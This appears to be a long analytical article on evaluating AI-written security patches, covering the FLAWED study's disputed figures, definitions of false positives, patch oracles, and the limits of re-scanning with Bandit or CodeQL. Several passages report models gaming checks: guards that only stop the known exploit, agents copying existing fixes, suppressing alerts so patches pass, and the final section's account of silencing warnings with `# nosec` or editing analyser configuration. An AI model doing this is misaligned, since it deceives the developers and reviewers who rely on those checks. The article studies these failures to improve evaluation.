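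Even the patches counted as fixes may be weaker than the table suggests. 1Password judged that more than a third of those in S1 and S2 were fragile because they blocked the route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. The Spring AI flaw, for example, let user input reach an evaluator that could run code. Both models often escaped particular characters in the input instead of switching to a restricted evaluator, which was the right fix. The choice is similar to the one in the YAML example between filtering for `os.system` and switching to `SafeLoader`. A stricter grader might have put some of the fragile patches in S3.

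When the prompt gave correct information about the flaw and the fix, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when it was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix. 山下 reports that a plausible but wrong proposed fix reduced the share of clean patches to 7.4%, from 24.7% with no proposal. In some of these runs, the model followed the prompt even though its own tools had returned evidence that contradicted it. The resulting patch is a hallucinated edit based on a false premise in the prompt. A false alarm from Bandit can also supply such a premise.

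### How models graded the patches

Mierczuk and colleagues had the models do most of the grading because 6,080 patches were too many to review by hand. The model that wrote a patch graded it first, in a fresh session with a separate prompt, and then the other model graded it. Both used the maintainers' fix as the standard. The published shares average the two grades with equal weight, and the researchers picked out disagreements for human review.

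The grades were unreliable. *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, collects the figures from the study's tables. The two models put 36.8% of patches in different classes. When human reviewers checked a sample, a model's grade of its own patch matched theirs across all five classes in 65.9% of cases. Agreement was higher on two narrower questions, at 87.7% on whether the patch had fixed the original flaw and 70.5% on whether it had introduced new bugs.

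Some grading errors made the models look better than they were. The graders used the Linux maintainers' first fix as the standard, although it contained an off-by-one error that the maintainers corrected in the next commit. Mierczuk and colleagues found 248 patches that repeated the error, of which the graders had caught only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that add a new vulnerability from 4.5% to roughly 8%. For the Chrome flaw, the graders also accepted many patches that only moved the vulnerability to another function.

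Other grading errors made the models look worse. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the grades for ActiveMQ treated an intended change in behaviour as a regression. Because some errors favoured the models and others didn't, it isn't clear whether the true share of clean fixes in these trials is above or below 26.0%.

### The dispute over the 26% figure

Trail of Bits objected mainly to the averaging. Two of the nine prompts, which made up 22% of the data, told the model to apply the wrong fix. In one working mode, which made up 36%, the model was not allowed to build or run code. The 26.0% therefore depends partly on how many trials of each type the researchers ran. It also depends heavily on which flaws they chose, because the share of clean fixes ranged from 3% for one flaw to 60% for another.

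This is a fair criticism of the headline, but the trials with bad information are still useful. Developers do sometimes misdiagnose a flaw, and Bandit once recommended replacing a JSON parser with a YAML one. It makes sense to report how models respond to such errors, but separately. 1Password has partly accepted the point. The title of its October update mentions the quality of the information, and the update acknowledges that the constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, but it keeps 26.0% as the overall average.

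Trail of Bits also reanalysed only the trials in which the model could run code and the prompt did not prescribe the wrong fix. In those trials, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

The 86% is an upper bound on the share of complete repairs, because every complete repair blocks the exploit. A guard that stops only that exploit also counts, and so would a patch that deleted the whole feature. Models that had the exploit were also told to stop once their patch defeated it, so they were working towards the result this figure measures. Trail of Bits itself notes that blocking the exploit does not establish a complete repair. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the figure far too generous. On PatchBench, the top three agents stopped over 97% of the PoCs but solved fewer than 60% of the tasks.

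Neither figure measures how models compare with people. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a much more hostile critique, points out that the study has no human baseline, and that the maintainers' first fix was defective in both of the codebases where the study allows a check. Two cases can't establish a human error rate, but they show that the flaws were hard for experts too. Mierczuk and colleagues also argue that anyone who understands the code well enough to approve such a patch could often have written a good one. That may be true, but they did not time any reviewers.

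All the parties have some interest in the result. 1Password used the study to launch a research unit. Trail of Bits built Buttercup and is a partner in OpenAI's programme for patching open-source software. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes from the programme's first week, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of the programme's patches. Another critic, Hussain, notes in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026) that the study's three authors all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. The PatchBench researchers received gifts from OpenAI, although their results are unflattering to its models. These interests are less worrying because 1Password released all 6,480 patches, so anyone can repeat the counts of blocked exploits and off-by-one errors.

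### Surplus code and wrong code

Nearly all the bad changes these two studies counted are wrong code, whereas the studies of ordinary bugs mostly counted surplus code. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask what removing the change would do.

| Change | Type | Effect of removing it | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging or extra validation beside a correct fix | Surplus, if it does no harm | The flaw stays fixed | Compare with a minimal repair, or remove blocks and retest |
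| Guard at the symptom | Wrong | The original crash returns | Run other attacks on the same flaw |
| Repair in the wrong place | Wrong | The original crash returns | Compare outputs on valid input |
| Deletion of a needed feature | Wrong | The feature and the flaw both return | Test the feature |
| Condition that is too broad | Wrong | The flaw returns, so someone has to narrow the condition | Run valid inputs that resemble the attack |

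A check for unnecessary code can pass incorrect code. If the mruby PoC were the only test, Goel and colleagues' block-removal method would count the agent's guard as fully necessary, because removing the guard brings the crash back. The guard is also short, so it would probably score well on a measure of patch size. Asking a model for a smaller patch does not prevent this kind of failure and might encourage it.

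A patch that correctly fixed the mruby compiler but also added 30 lines of harmless logging could pass all of PatchBench's checks, and a grader could put it in S1. Invasive patches can pass these checks even when they do harm. Shen and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex and Atlantis left the root cause partly unfixed. These patches changed surrounding program state in ways that no test input exercised.

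S2 in the FLAWED study probably contains both types of edit. A patch may have changed the application's behaviour because the repair itself was too broad, or because the model made a correct repair and then altered something else nearby. A developer could remove the extra change and keep the fix, but would have to rewrite a repair that was too broad. The published 20.1% doesn't separate the two, so it can't be used to estimate how often models over-edit when they fix security flaws.

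## What does "false positive" mean after a repair, and how is it measured?

A false positive is a positive result that should have been negative, so its meaning depends on what is being tested. It is a false alarm when an analyser scans code, but a bad patch that passed when a repair system checks a patch. Papers on automated repair use the term in both senses, and sometimes for other errors too. A claim that a system "reduces false positives" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which errors were counted and what total they were divided by.

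### One run of 100 alerts

Suppose an analyser reports 100 alerts, of which 60 point to real flaws and 40 are false alarms. A model patches all 60 flaws and 24 of the false alarms, and correctly leaves the other 16 alone. The system re-scans the code after each patch and accepts the patch if the original alert has gone and no new one has appeared. A careful reviewer later works out what each patch did.

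| Patch | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair of a real flaw | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong repair of a real flaw | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Needless repair, harmless | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Needless repair that breaks something | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All patches | 72 | 12 | 84 |

Ten of the twelve rejected patches each triggered one new alert. Eight of these alerts were false, and six of those eight were on patches that were fine. The other two rejected patches still had their original alert.

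This invented run contains four quantities that papers confuse, and the opposite error, in which the system rejects a correct patch.

| Quantity | Formula | In this run |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm share | False alarms ÷ all alerts | 40/100 = 40% |
| Needless-repair rate | False alarms that the model patches ÷ all false alarms | 24/40 = 60% |
| False-acceptance share | Wrong patches accepted ÷ all patches accepted | 18/72 = 25% |
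| False share of new alerts | False new alerts on patched code ÷ all new alerts on patched code | 8/10 = 80% |
| False-rejection rate | Correct patches rejected ÷ all correct patches | 6/60 = 10% |

A patch counts as wrong here if it leaves the flaw in place or breaks something, so an unnecessary but harmless repair counts as correct. If every unnecessary repair counted as wrong, the false-acceptance share would be 36/72, or 50%. Dividing the 18 wrong patches that were accepted by all 24 wrong patches, instead of by all 72 accepted ones, would give 75%, which is closer to how statisticians usually define a false-positive rate.

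These rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a better analyser reported only the 60 real flaws. The false-alarm share would fall from 40% to zero, but the system would accept 50 patches, 14 of them wrong, so the false-acceptance share would rise from 25% to 28%. It would rise even though no patch had got worse, because the total would no longer include the harmless but unnecessary repairs. Gajjar and colleagues' results for SecureFixAgent include a column of false positives, and its meaning depends on which of these quantities it reports.

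### False alarms before the patch

Real data can produce the same spread. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025) checked Bandit's results by hand for flaws that let an outsider run commands. Bandit reported 81 real flaws and 103 false alarms, missed one flaw, and correctly left three safe cases unflagged. The study gives the false positives as 54%, which is their share of all cases. They are 56% of the alerts and 97% of the safe cases. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on how many safe cases the researchers included that Bandit had no reason to flag.

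A system can filter out some false alarms before it repairs anything. In *Verify Before You Fix* (2026), an agent first tried to exploit each suspected flaw. This step rejected 59% to 62% of the detector's false alarms, depending on the programming language, so about two in five would still have reached the repair stage.

Models often change code in response to false alarms. *SecReason* (2026) measured this with 15 programming tasks on which two open-weight models reliably wrote secure code. The researchers loosened the analyser's rules until the rules flagged secure code. In a task that required hashing, for example, one rule flagged any call to `hashlib`, Python's standard hashing library. After each alert, the model received a warning and rewrote its answer, up to twice.

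The researchers audited 92 of these repair rounds, and the model accepted the false warning in 75% of them. It accepted the warning from the outset in 53% of the rounds, and in another 22% it accepted the warning at first but questioned it partway through its reasoning. Under rules like the `hashlib` one, the needless repairs raised the share of programs that failed their functional tests from 5.3% to 14.7% for one model and from zero to 10.7% for the other. The 75% only approximates the needless-repair rate, because it is a share of rounds and one false alarm can cause two rounds. The `hashlib` rule is also an extreme case, because no program that used the library as intended could pass the re-scan.

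### False alarms after the patch

Scanning the patched code can raise new false alarms. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) had Llama 3.3 write patches for about 21,000 issues from Python projects, most of them unrelated to security. They scanned each changed file before and after the patch with Semgrep, CodeQL and Bandit, and looked only at new alerts. To limit false alarms, they counted a vulnerability only if at least two of the three tools reported it in the same file.

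| Author of the patches | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | All new alerts | Kept after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 1,055 | 323 | 62 | 1,440 | 185 |
| The projects' developers | 1,348 | 9 | 41 | 1,398 | 20 |

Before the vote, the model and the developers look about equally bad. After it, the model has introduced nine times as many vulnerabilities. The study's main finding therefore depends on how it treats alerts that only one tool raised, which for the developers came mostly from Bandit. (The counts for each tool are from the study's table, and its running text gives different ones for Bandit. The developers' 20 vulnerabilities are from the running text. The table gives 17, the number of files that contained them.)

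The vote probably removes many false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many there were. Sajadi and colleagues did not check the discarded alerts by hand, and they acknowledge that the vote may discard real flaws. It always discards an alert for a flaw that only one tool has a rule for. Alerts that the tools agree on can also be false. For example, all three analysers raised the same false alarm on the plain `yaml.load(stream)` call that Hardaway tested, and the vote would have kept it.

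### Oracles from loose to strict

The remaining two quantities, false acceptance and false rejection, depend on the oracle, the method used to decide whether a patch is correct. The table lists the common oracles from loosest to strictest. A regression test is part of the project's existing test suite, and a developer's test is one that the project's developers added with their fix.

| Oracle | Question | What it misses |
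|---|---|---|
| Re-scan | Does the analyser still report the flaw? | Flaws that its rules don't describe, and broken features |
| One PoC | Does the known attack still work? | Other routes to the same flaw, and broken features |
| Several PoCs | Do variants of the attack work? | Variants that nobody generated, and broken features |
| Regression tests | Does the old test suite still pass? | Anything the suite doesn't exercise, often including the flaw |
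| Developer's tests | Does the program behave as its maintainers intended near the flaw? | Cases the maintainers didn't write down |
| Comparison with a reference program | Does it behave like a correctly repaired copy on many inputs? | Inputs that nobody tried, and whether a difference matters |
| Human audit | Does an expert think the patch is right? | Whatever the expert overlooks |

The order assumes that each check is added to those above it. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that, for a fixed set of patches, adding a test can't increase the number that pass. On their own, regression tests are often less strict than a single PoC, because most were written before anyone knew about the flaw.

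*SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, calls the re-scan "reinspection" and lists several tools that rely on it. One of them, RLFixer, repairs code that fails to release files or memory and then reruns the detector that found the leak.

Even expert repairs can block one way to exploit a flaw and leave another open. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PyYAML, whose maintainers fixed a flaw in 2020 and later had to fix it again because attackers could still run code. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count a repair as successful if the original proof-of-concept exploit stops working. Shen and colleagues found that this criterion inflated the solve rate on PatchBench 1.83-fold. *P2Patch* (2026) tested patches for 101 flaws in C, C++ and Java. After the system had accepted a patch, an attacking agent searched for new ways to exploit the flaw, and it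 found one in 41% of runs.

Comparing a patched program with a reference finds more errors than tests do, but many of the differences are hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. When run on generated inputs, 260 of them behaved differently from the developers' version. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do.

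Experts also disagree. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Five developers looked at each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 of them. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the number of flaws that now need patches.

### What developer's tests reveal

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how many patches stop a PoC but fail the developer's test. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in Rust and 25 in C or C++. They tested each patch in four phases:

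1. **Build.** The patched program has to compile.
2. **PoC.** The researchers run the PoC ten times, since some flaws appear only on some runs, and none may trigger the flaw.
3. **Regression tests.** The project's existing tests have to pass.
4. **Developer's test.** The researchers add the test from the developers' own fix and run the suite again.

Pogorelec also describes a bug in PHP's `range()` function that shows what the last phase adds. The function lists the values between two endpoints, and the PoC calls `range(9.9, [])`, with a number and an empty array. PHP checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding the internal codes for their types. The codes for a number and an array could have the same total as those for two strings, so PHP tried to read text where there was none and crashed.

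PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A defensive patch keeps the sum but raises an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. However, PHP should accept `range(9.9, '0')` and convert the string to a number, and the defensive patch rejects that call. The developers' test checks for the exact list the call should return, so only their patch passes.

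Le and colleagues ran three Claude models on all 112 bugs. The last column shows the PoC's false-acceptance share if we treat the developer's test as the truth.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes regression tests | Passes developer's test | Stops the PoC but fails the developer's test, as a share of patches that stop the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
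| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developer's test. The paper gives this as both 33% of the accepted patches and 29% of all the bugs. Nearly every patch passed the old regression tests, so they barely helped to separate good patches from bad.

From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the pass rate rose by 17 percentage points on the developer's tests and 13 on the PoC. Over that whole period, the paper's figures don't support its claim that success on the developer's tests improves much more slowly than success on the PoC. The gap between the two rates is still large, but it began to narrow with the newest of the three models.

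Showing an agent the PoC can also raise the false-acceptance share. Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on the Go bugs with and without the PoC, which was a short readable program. When the agent saw the PoC, its patches stopped it for 95% of bugs, up from 69%, but they passed the developer's tests for only 48%, up from 42%. By these figures, about 49% of the patches that stopped the PoC were wrong when the agent had seen it, compared with about 40% when it hadn't. For the C and C++ bugs, where the PoC was usually an unreadable data file, seeing it made no difference to either rate.

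Agents sometimes found an existing fix instead of working one out, and none of the five rates captures this. In separate case studies, one agent fetched the developers' fix from the web, another copied an earlier related fix from the project's history, and a third read the fix in a file that the researchers had left accessible. These patches were correct, so no oracle should have rejected them, but they provide little evidence of whether the agent could repair a new flaw.

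A developer's test still checks only part of what the maintainers wanted. It can miss errors or be so specific that it rejects a valid alternative patch. The 112 bugs also come from projects that write a test for each fix, and these are probably better maintained than most. Le and colleagues treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intentions, not as proof that it is correct.

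### Testing the oracles

Measuring how often an oracle is wrong requires checking its verdicts. Meta did this on a small scale in 2025 for AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 memory errors in C and C++ programs. The oracle first checked that the patched program compiled and no longer crashed on the input that had originally crashed it. It then fuzzed the program for ten minutes. Finally, it compared the program's internal values after the patched function returned with those of a correctly repaired copy.

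On a simpler subset of 113 errors, the models of the time patched about 60% when judged by the first check alone, but only 5% to 11% when judged by all three. Those rates are now out of date, and Meta obtained them with a basic patch generator that could change only one function. The audit of the oracle, in which security experts reviewed 44 of the patches that had passed fuzzing, is less dated.

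| Experts' verdict | Passes the comparison | Fails the comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

Fuzzing had accepted all 44 patches, but 39 were wrong, a false-acceptance share of 89%. The comparison accepted 12 patches, of which 7 were wrong, reducing the share to 58%. Meta describes the comparison as 84% accurate because it agreed with the experts on 37 of the 44 patches. The 58% is the relevant figure for someone about to install an accepted patch. The comparison rejected none of the five correct patches, but five is too few to show that it rarely rejects correct ones.

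Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, got much better results with two sets of tests. Their benchmark has 100 flaws from 60 Python projects. For each flaw, it includes the project's ordinary functional tests and an exploit test adapted from the developers' fix. Six repair systems produced 119 patches that passed the exploit test, and 104 of these also passed the functional tests. Two of the researchers compared the 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 equivalent, so the false-acceptance share was 6%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 before they discussed their differences.

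The exploit test alone would have accepted the other 15 patches too. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have been correct and failed only because a test was fragile, but they reviewed only the 104. The exploit test's false-acceptance share is therefore between 5% (6/119) and 18% (21/119). Even the upper end is well below the 33% that Le and colleagues found for Opus 4.7. One likely reason is that an exploit test adapted from the developers' own fix is more like a developer's test than like a PoC.

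Other audits also show that the number of patches counted as correct depends on the definition of "correct". Of the 51 patches in *CodeMechanic* (2026) that passed a replay of the proof of concept (PoC), only 17 did the same thing as the developers' repair, but the auditors considered some of the others acceptable as temporary protection.

A static analyser can also serve as a second opinion on an exploit test. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had a Gemini Flash model write 319 patches for 64 flaws in Java programs, and gave each a security score:

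```
S = P × (1 − min(W_after / max(W_before, 1), 1))
```

P is 1 if the patch blocks the exploit and 0 if it doesn't. W is the number of Semgrep warnings, counted before and after the patch. A patch that blocks the exploit and cuts the warnings from four to one scores 0.75. If the code had only one warning and the patch leaves it in place, the patch scores zero, even if it blocks the exploit and the warning was a false alarm.

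Semgrep seems to have made no difference in practice. Eighty patches blocked the exploit, and the average score was 0.251, which is 80/319 rounded to three decimal places. All 80 must therefore have received full marks, so Semgrep didn't catch any bad patches that the exploit test had missed or penalise any good ones.

Using exploit tests, Al-Maamari found 33 patches that passed all the functional tests but remained exploitable, and reports them as 10.3% of all patches. A team that relied on functional tests alone would have accepted 112 patches, so its false-acceptance share would have been 33/112, or 29%.

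### Correct patches that fail

A stricter oracle accepts fewer bad patches, but it may also reject more good ones. In a detect-repair-validate loop, each false rejection sends a correct patch back to the model with a request to change it, which can lead to unnecessary edits.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for tests that coding agents write themselves. It used 619 ordinary software issues and 82,579 patches that the official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. For each issue, it calculated the share of incorrect patches that an agent's tests rejected and the share of correct patches that they accepted, then averaged each share across issues. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches, the highest figure for any agent, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1%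 of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. Runs that gave no clear verdict counted against the agent on both measures, so GPT-5.6 Sol's false-rejection rate may be slightly below the implied 49.8%.

Some of these rejections came from requirements that the agent had invented. In one issue, the Caddy web server couldn't start if its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that also required an error message when the list was empty. The test rejected a correct patch that didn't produce this message, though neither the issue nor the official tests required it.

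Automated tools for detecting bad patches also reject some correct ones. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (2026) examined 16 bugs for which every available patch was correct. For 13 of them, at least one tool rejected all the patches. Wu and colleagues describe an older method that assumes a good patch barely changes how a program runs on inputs that already worked. It rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches, partly because a legitimate repair sometimes restructures the code.

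A correct patch can also fail because of the way the tests are run. Le and colleagues describe an agent that correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a Go web framework, and then updated one of the project's tests to cover it. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the evaluation program tried to insert the developers' version, it couldn't find the lines it expected and stopped, so the benchmark recorded a failed patch. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the bugs in one full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' test.

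## What can a second scan catch, and what must it miss?

The re-scan is the loosest of these oracles, but many repair loops depend on it. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a commercial loop in which an agent writes a fix for an alert, reruns CodeQL, tries again if necessary and then opens a draft change for a developer to review. SecureFixAgent is a research system of the same kind. Gajjar and colleagues published its loop as pseudocode, so readers can work out what each step can do about spurious edits.

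### SecureFixAgent's loop

In slightly simplified form, their Algorithm 1 runs as follows, where N is the limit on rounds:

```
i = 0
repeat
    R = Bandit's report on the file
    if R is empty, leave the loop
    for each alert in R
        give the model the flagged segment, the alert and the whole file
        if the model judges the alert to be real
            replace the segment with the model's patch
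    i = i + 1
until R is empty or i >= N
run Bandit a last time and return the file
```

This loop never rejects or reverts a patch. If the model's first attempt leaves the flaw in place, that attempt stays in the file and the next round starts from it. After the last scan, the loop returns the file whatever Bandit reports.

This can leave an ineffective fix behind as unnecessary code. Suppose the model first responds to the `yaml.load` alert by adding the filter for `os.system`. Bandit still reports the call, so in the second round the model switches to `SafeLoader`. The next report is empty and the loop stops, but the useless filter may still be in the file.

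### The acceptance rule

Other loops judge each patch separately. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes an agent that repairs Java code flagged by SonarQube, which checks code quality as well as security. The agent accepts a patch only if the project still builds, the target alert has gone, no new alert has appeared and the project's tests pass. If a check fails, the agent tells the model why. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) reports that GitHub has used nearly the same criteria to evaluate Copilot Autofix, its tool for suggesting single fixes.

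The analyser's part of this rule is simple to state. Let A(C) be the set of alerts on a program C, and suppose that a patch written for alert a turns C into C′. The re-scan accepts the patch if

```
a ∉ A(C′)   and   A(C′) ⊆ A(C)
```

The first condition means that the target alert is gone, and the second means that there are no new alerts. Because a patch moves lines, Joos and colleagues map each line to its new position so that an old alert that has moved down ten lines doesn't count as new. The mapping fails if the agent deletes a flagged line and reinserts it elsewhere, and the old alert is then counted as new.

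Algorithm 1 uses a cruder test, checking whether A(C) is empty for the whole file. It doesn't penalise a patch for causing a new alert, but leaves the alert to be fixed in the next round.

### Why surplus code passes

A re-scan can't reject code for being unnecessary, because its verdict depends only on the alerts the analyser raises for the patched program. Suppose one patch makes the minimal repair and another makes the same repair but adds surplus code. If the surplus code doesn't match any rule or disturb an existing match, the analyser raises the same alerts for both patches, so both must get the same verdict.

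This is why the long version of `read_settings` would pass. None of its eleven extra lines matches a Bandit rule, not even the line that can write users' passwords to the log.

A re-scan can still catch unnecessary code by accident. For example, Bandit's rule B101 reports `assert` statements. If a model adds the unnecessary line `assert stream is not None`, the re-scan finds a new alert and the patch fails, but the same check written with `if` and `raise` would pass.

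A better analyser wouldn't solve this problem. Even one that reported every real flaw and nothing else would accept harmless surplus code, because that code contains no flaw. *SoK* lists constraint validation as the other way to validate a patch by static analysis, and it has the same limitation. It uses a solver to verify that the patched program meets a stated security condition, which a program can do even with unnecessary code in it.

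Cao and colleagues measured how often ordinary edits make an alert disappear. They started with 172 real flaws in JavaScript packages, all of which CodeQL detected by tracing untrusted input to a dangerous operation. A model that was not told about the alerts refactored one function on each path, three times per flaw. The 516 valid rewrites changed a median of 14 lines, for example by adding early returns or merging regular expressions, and CodeQL still reported the original flaw in every one. The three rewrites of a function were usually much the same, so they amount to fewer than 516 independent trials. The result also doesn't show how often such edits trigger new alerts.

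Deleting code is an even surer way to pass. It usually removes alerts and rarely adds any, and an empty file satisfies the rule. A file with a syntax error can pass too, because the analyser can't parse it and so reports nothing. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, discarded such files when they reran Alrashedy and colleagues' loop with Semgrep as the checker, but many programs still broke. For the smallest of their three models, the share of programs with Semgrep alerts fell from 74.0% to 1.4%, but only 46.6% of programs both worked and had no alerts. Another 52.0% had no alerts but didn't work. The strongest model did better, though its share of working programs still fell from 96% to 72%.

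### How a loop could reduce spurious edits

A loop contains other steps that might reduce spurious edits, but most of them don't need a second scan. In Algorithm 1, the model decides whether each alert is real before it patches anything, so it avoids a needless repair whenever it recognises a false alarm. The model makes this decision without a second scan, so a single-pass system could include the same step.

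This triage can work well. One of CodeCureAgent's developers checked 291 of the agent's decisions by hand. The agent had classified 191 alerts as real, 5 of them wrongly, and 100 as false, 19 of them wrongly. It therefore chose to repair 5 of the 86 false alarms in the sample, or about 6%. Most of the alerts concerned code quality, so the figure for security alerts could be quite different.

Some loops have no triage. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents*, Gong, Gong and colleagues (2024) sent everything that CodeQL or Bandit flagged back to the model, told it the code was vulnerable and named the type of flaw. When the alarm is false, such a prompt encourages the model to change code that doesn't have that flaw.

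Algorithm 1 also patches one segment at a time, which Gajjar and colleagues say minimises unintended changes. This prevents the model from editing the rest of the file, but if the segment is a whole function, it can still contain all eleven surplus lines in `read_settings`. The restriction can also rule out the correct repair when it belongs elsewhere, as it did in mruby. Gajjar and colleagues report that some patches requiring edits to several files remained incomplete. The analyser supplies the line number for this step, but it does so in the first scan.

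The re-scan is needed only to reject patches that leave or add an alert. It works when the flagged pattern survives the patch. Bandit would still report `read_settings` with either the filter for `os.system` or the invented `yaml.SecureLoader`, because both versions call `yaml.load` without a safe loader. A re-scan can therefore catch some ineffective fixes and some hallucinated edits, but it can't detect over-editing.

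### How a loop can add edits

Cheng warns that spurious findings can prompt unnecessary edits, and a loop repeats that risk each time a finding reappears. Suppose Bandit raises a false alarm and the model correctly leaves the code alone. Algorithm 1 cannot record that decision, so the alert appears in the next report and the model has to judge it again. The report never becomes empty, so the loop continues until it reaches its limit.

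Let q be the chance that the model mistakes the false alarm for a real flaw in any one round. It leaves the code alone in a given round with probability 1 − q, and in all N rounds with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance of at least one needless repair is therefore

```
1 − (1 − q)^N
```

| Chance per round (q) | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
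| 25% | 25% | 58% | 76% |

Three rounds is realistic, since SecureFixAgent took three or four on average. With CodeCureAgent's error rate of about 6%, three rounds would give a 16% chance of a needless repair. The models in *SecReason* accepted 75% of false warnings, although under deliberately bad rules, and at that rate the chance would be 98%. The risk also grows with the number of false alarms. If a file has five and q is 10%, the model has a 79% chance of needlessly patching at least one within three rounds.

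The formula assumes that q stays the same and that each judgement is independent of the earlier ones. Neither is likely to be quite true. The model gets the same alert each time, often with the same code, and if it always gives the same verdict, the 27% falls back to 10%. But Gajjar and colleagues describe later rounds as using refined prompts and feedback, and a repeated alert might make a model more likely to judge it real. If q rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, the chance over three rounds would be about 50%.

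Repetition also helps fix real flaws, for the same reason. Under the same assumptions, a model that recognises and fixes a flaw 80% of the time in a single round would fix it within three rounds 99% of the time. Extra rounds produce more real repairs but also more needless ones, and whether they are worthwhile depends on how many of the alerts are false.

CodeCureAgent suppresses any alert that it judges false, usually with a comment on the flagged line, so the alert no longer appears in later reports. However, a suppressed alert always passes the re-scan, even if the flaw was real. In the full trial of 1,000 alerts, the agent classified 304 as false and suppressed 303 of them in a way that passed every check. If the hand-checked sample is representative, roughly a fifth of those 303 were real.

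A correct repair can also fail to clear its alert. Calmcode's tutorial *bandit* shows a program that opens an address with Python's `urlopen`. Bandit warns about this call because an address starting with `file:` could make the program read a file from its own disk. The program already checks that the address starts with `http:` or `https:`, but Bandit reports the call anyway. If a model added this check as a repair, the alert would remain even though the flaw was fixed. Algorithm 1 would then present the line for repair again, and the model could clear the alert only by replacing the call or silencing Bandit. Until Brown corrected the YAML rule, a model that passed `SafeLoader` by position would have had the same problem.

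Sometimes an alert conflicts with what the program is supposed to do. Lunghi and colleagues gave models Semgrep's alerts while they were writing web servers. The specification required each server to accept connections from outside its container, and one of Semgrep's rules flags the setting that allows this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. Removing it clears the alert but typically leaves a server that can't be reached from outside the container. The experiment involved new code rather than repairs, but a repair loop sends the model the same kind of message.

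### Flaws outside the rules

A re-scan can only report flaws that the analyser has a rule for. Bandit's *Test Plugins*, a page of its manual, sorts the rules into seven groups:

- miscellaneous tests
- misconfigured frameworks
- risky function calls
- risky imports
- cryptography
- injection
- cross-site scripting

A missing permission check has no call, import or string for a rule to match, so Bandit reports nothing before or after the patch. Gajjar and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Bandit's rules leaves other flaws unaddressed. Re-scanning with Bandit also won't detect such a flaw if the patch introduces it.

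CodeQL also has gaps in coverage. Gong and colleagues used a benchmark with 69 types of flaw. CodeQL had security queries for 26 of them, so four people also reviewed the code by hand. Lunghi and colleagues compared analysers with independent security tests. On one set of tasks, Semgrep and Bandit together flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On another they flagged 80% to 94%, but the benchmark's creators had chosen those tasks because analysers flagged typical solutions. How much a re-scan can catch therefore depends heavily on the type of flaw.

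The re-scan may also use fewer rules than the scan that raised the alert. GitHub's agent validates its fixes with CodeQL's standard set of queries. According to GitHub's *autofix for code scanning*, the agent can't confirm a fix for an alert from a custom query or the extended security set. Such an alert would be missing from the second report even if the model had changed nothing.

### Silencing and rewriting

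A comment that suppresses warnings, such as `# nosec`, also satisfies the acceptance rule, and in Algorithm 1 the model could add one inside the segment it is patching. An agent that can edit the whole project could also change Bandit's configuration files to skip a rule or exclude a directory. Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` option makes it report the commented lines anyway, but this also brings back every false alarm that developers have already dismissed with `# nosec`.

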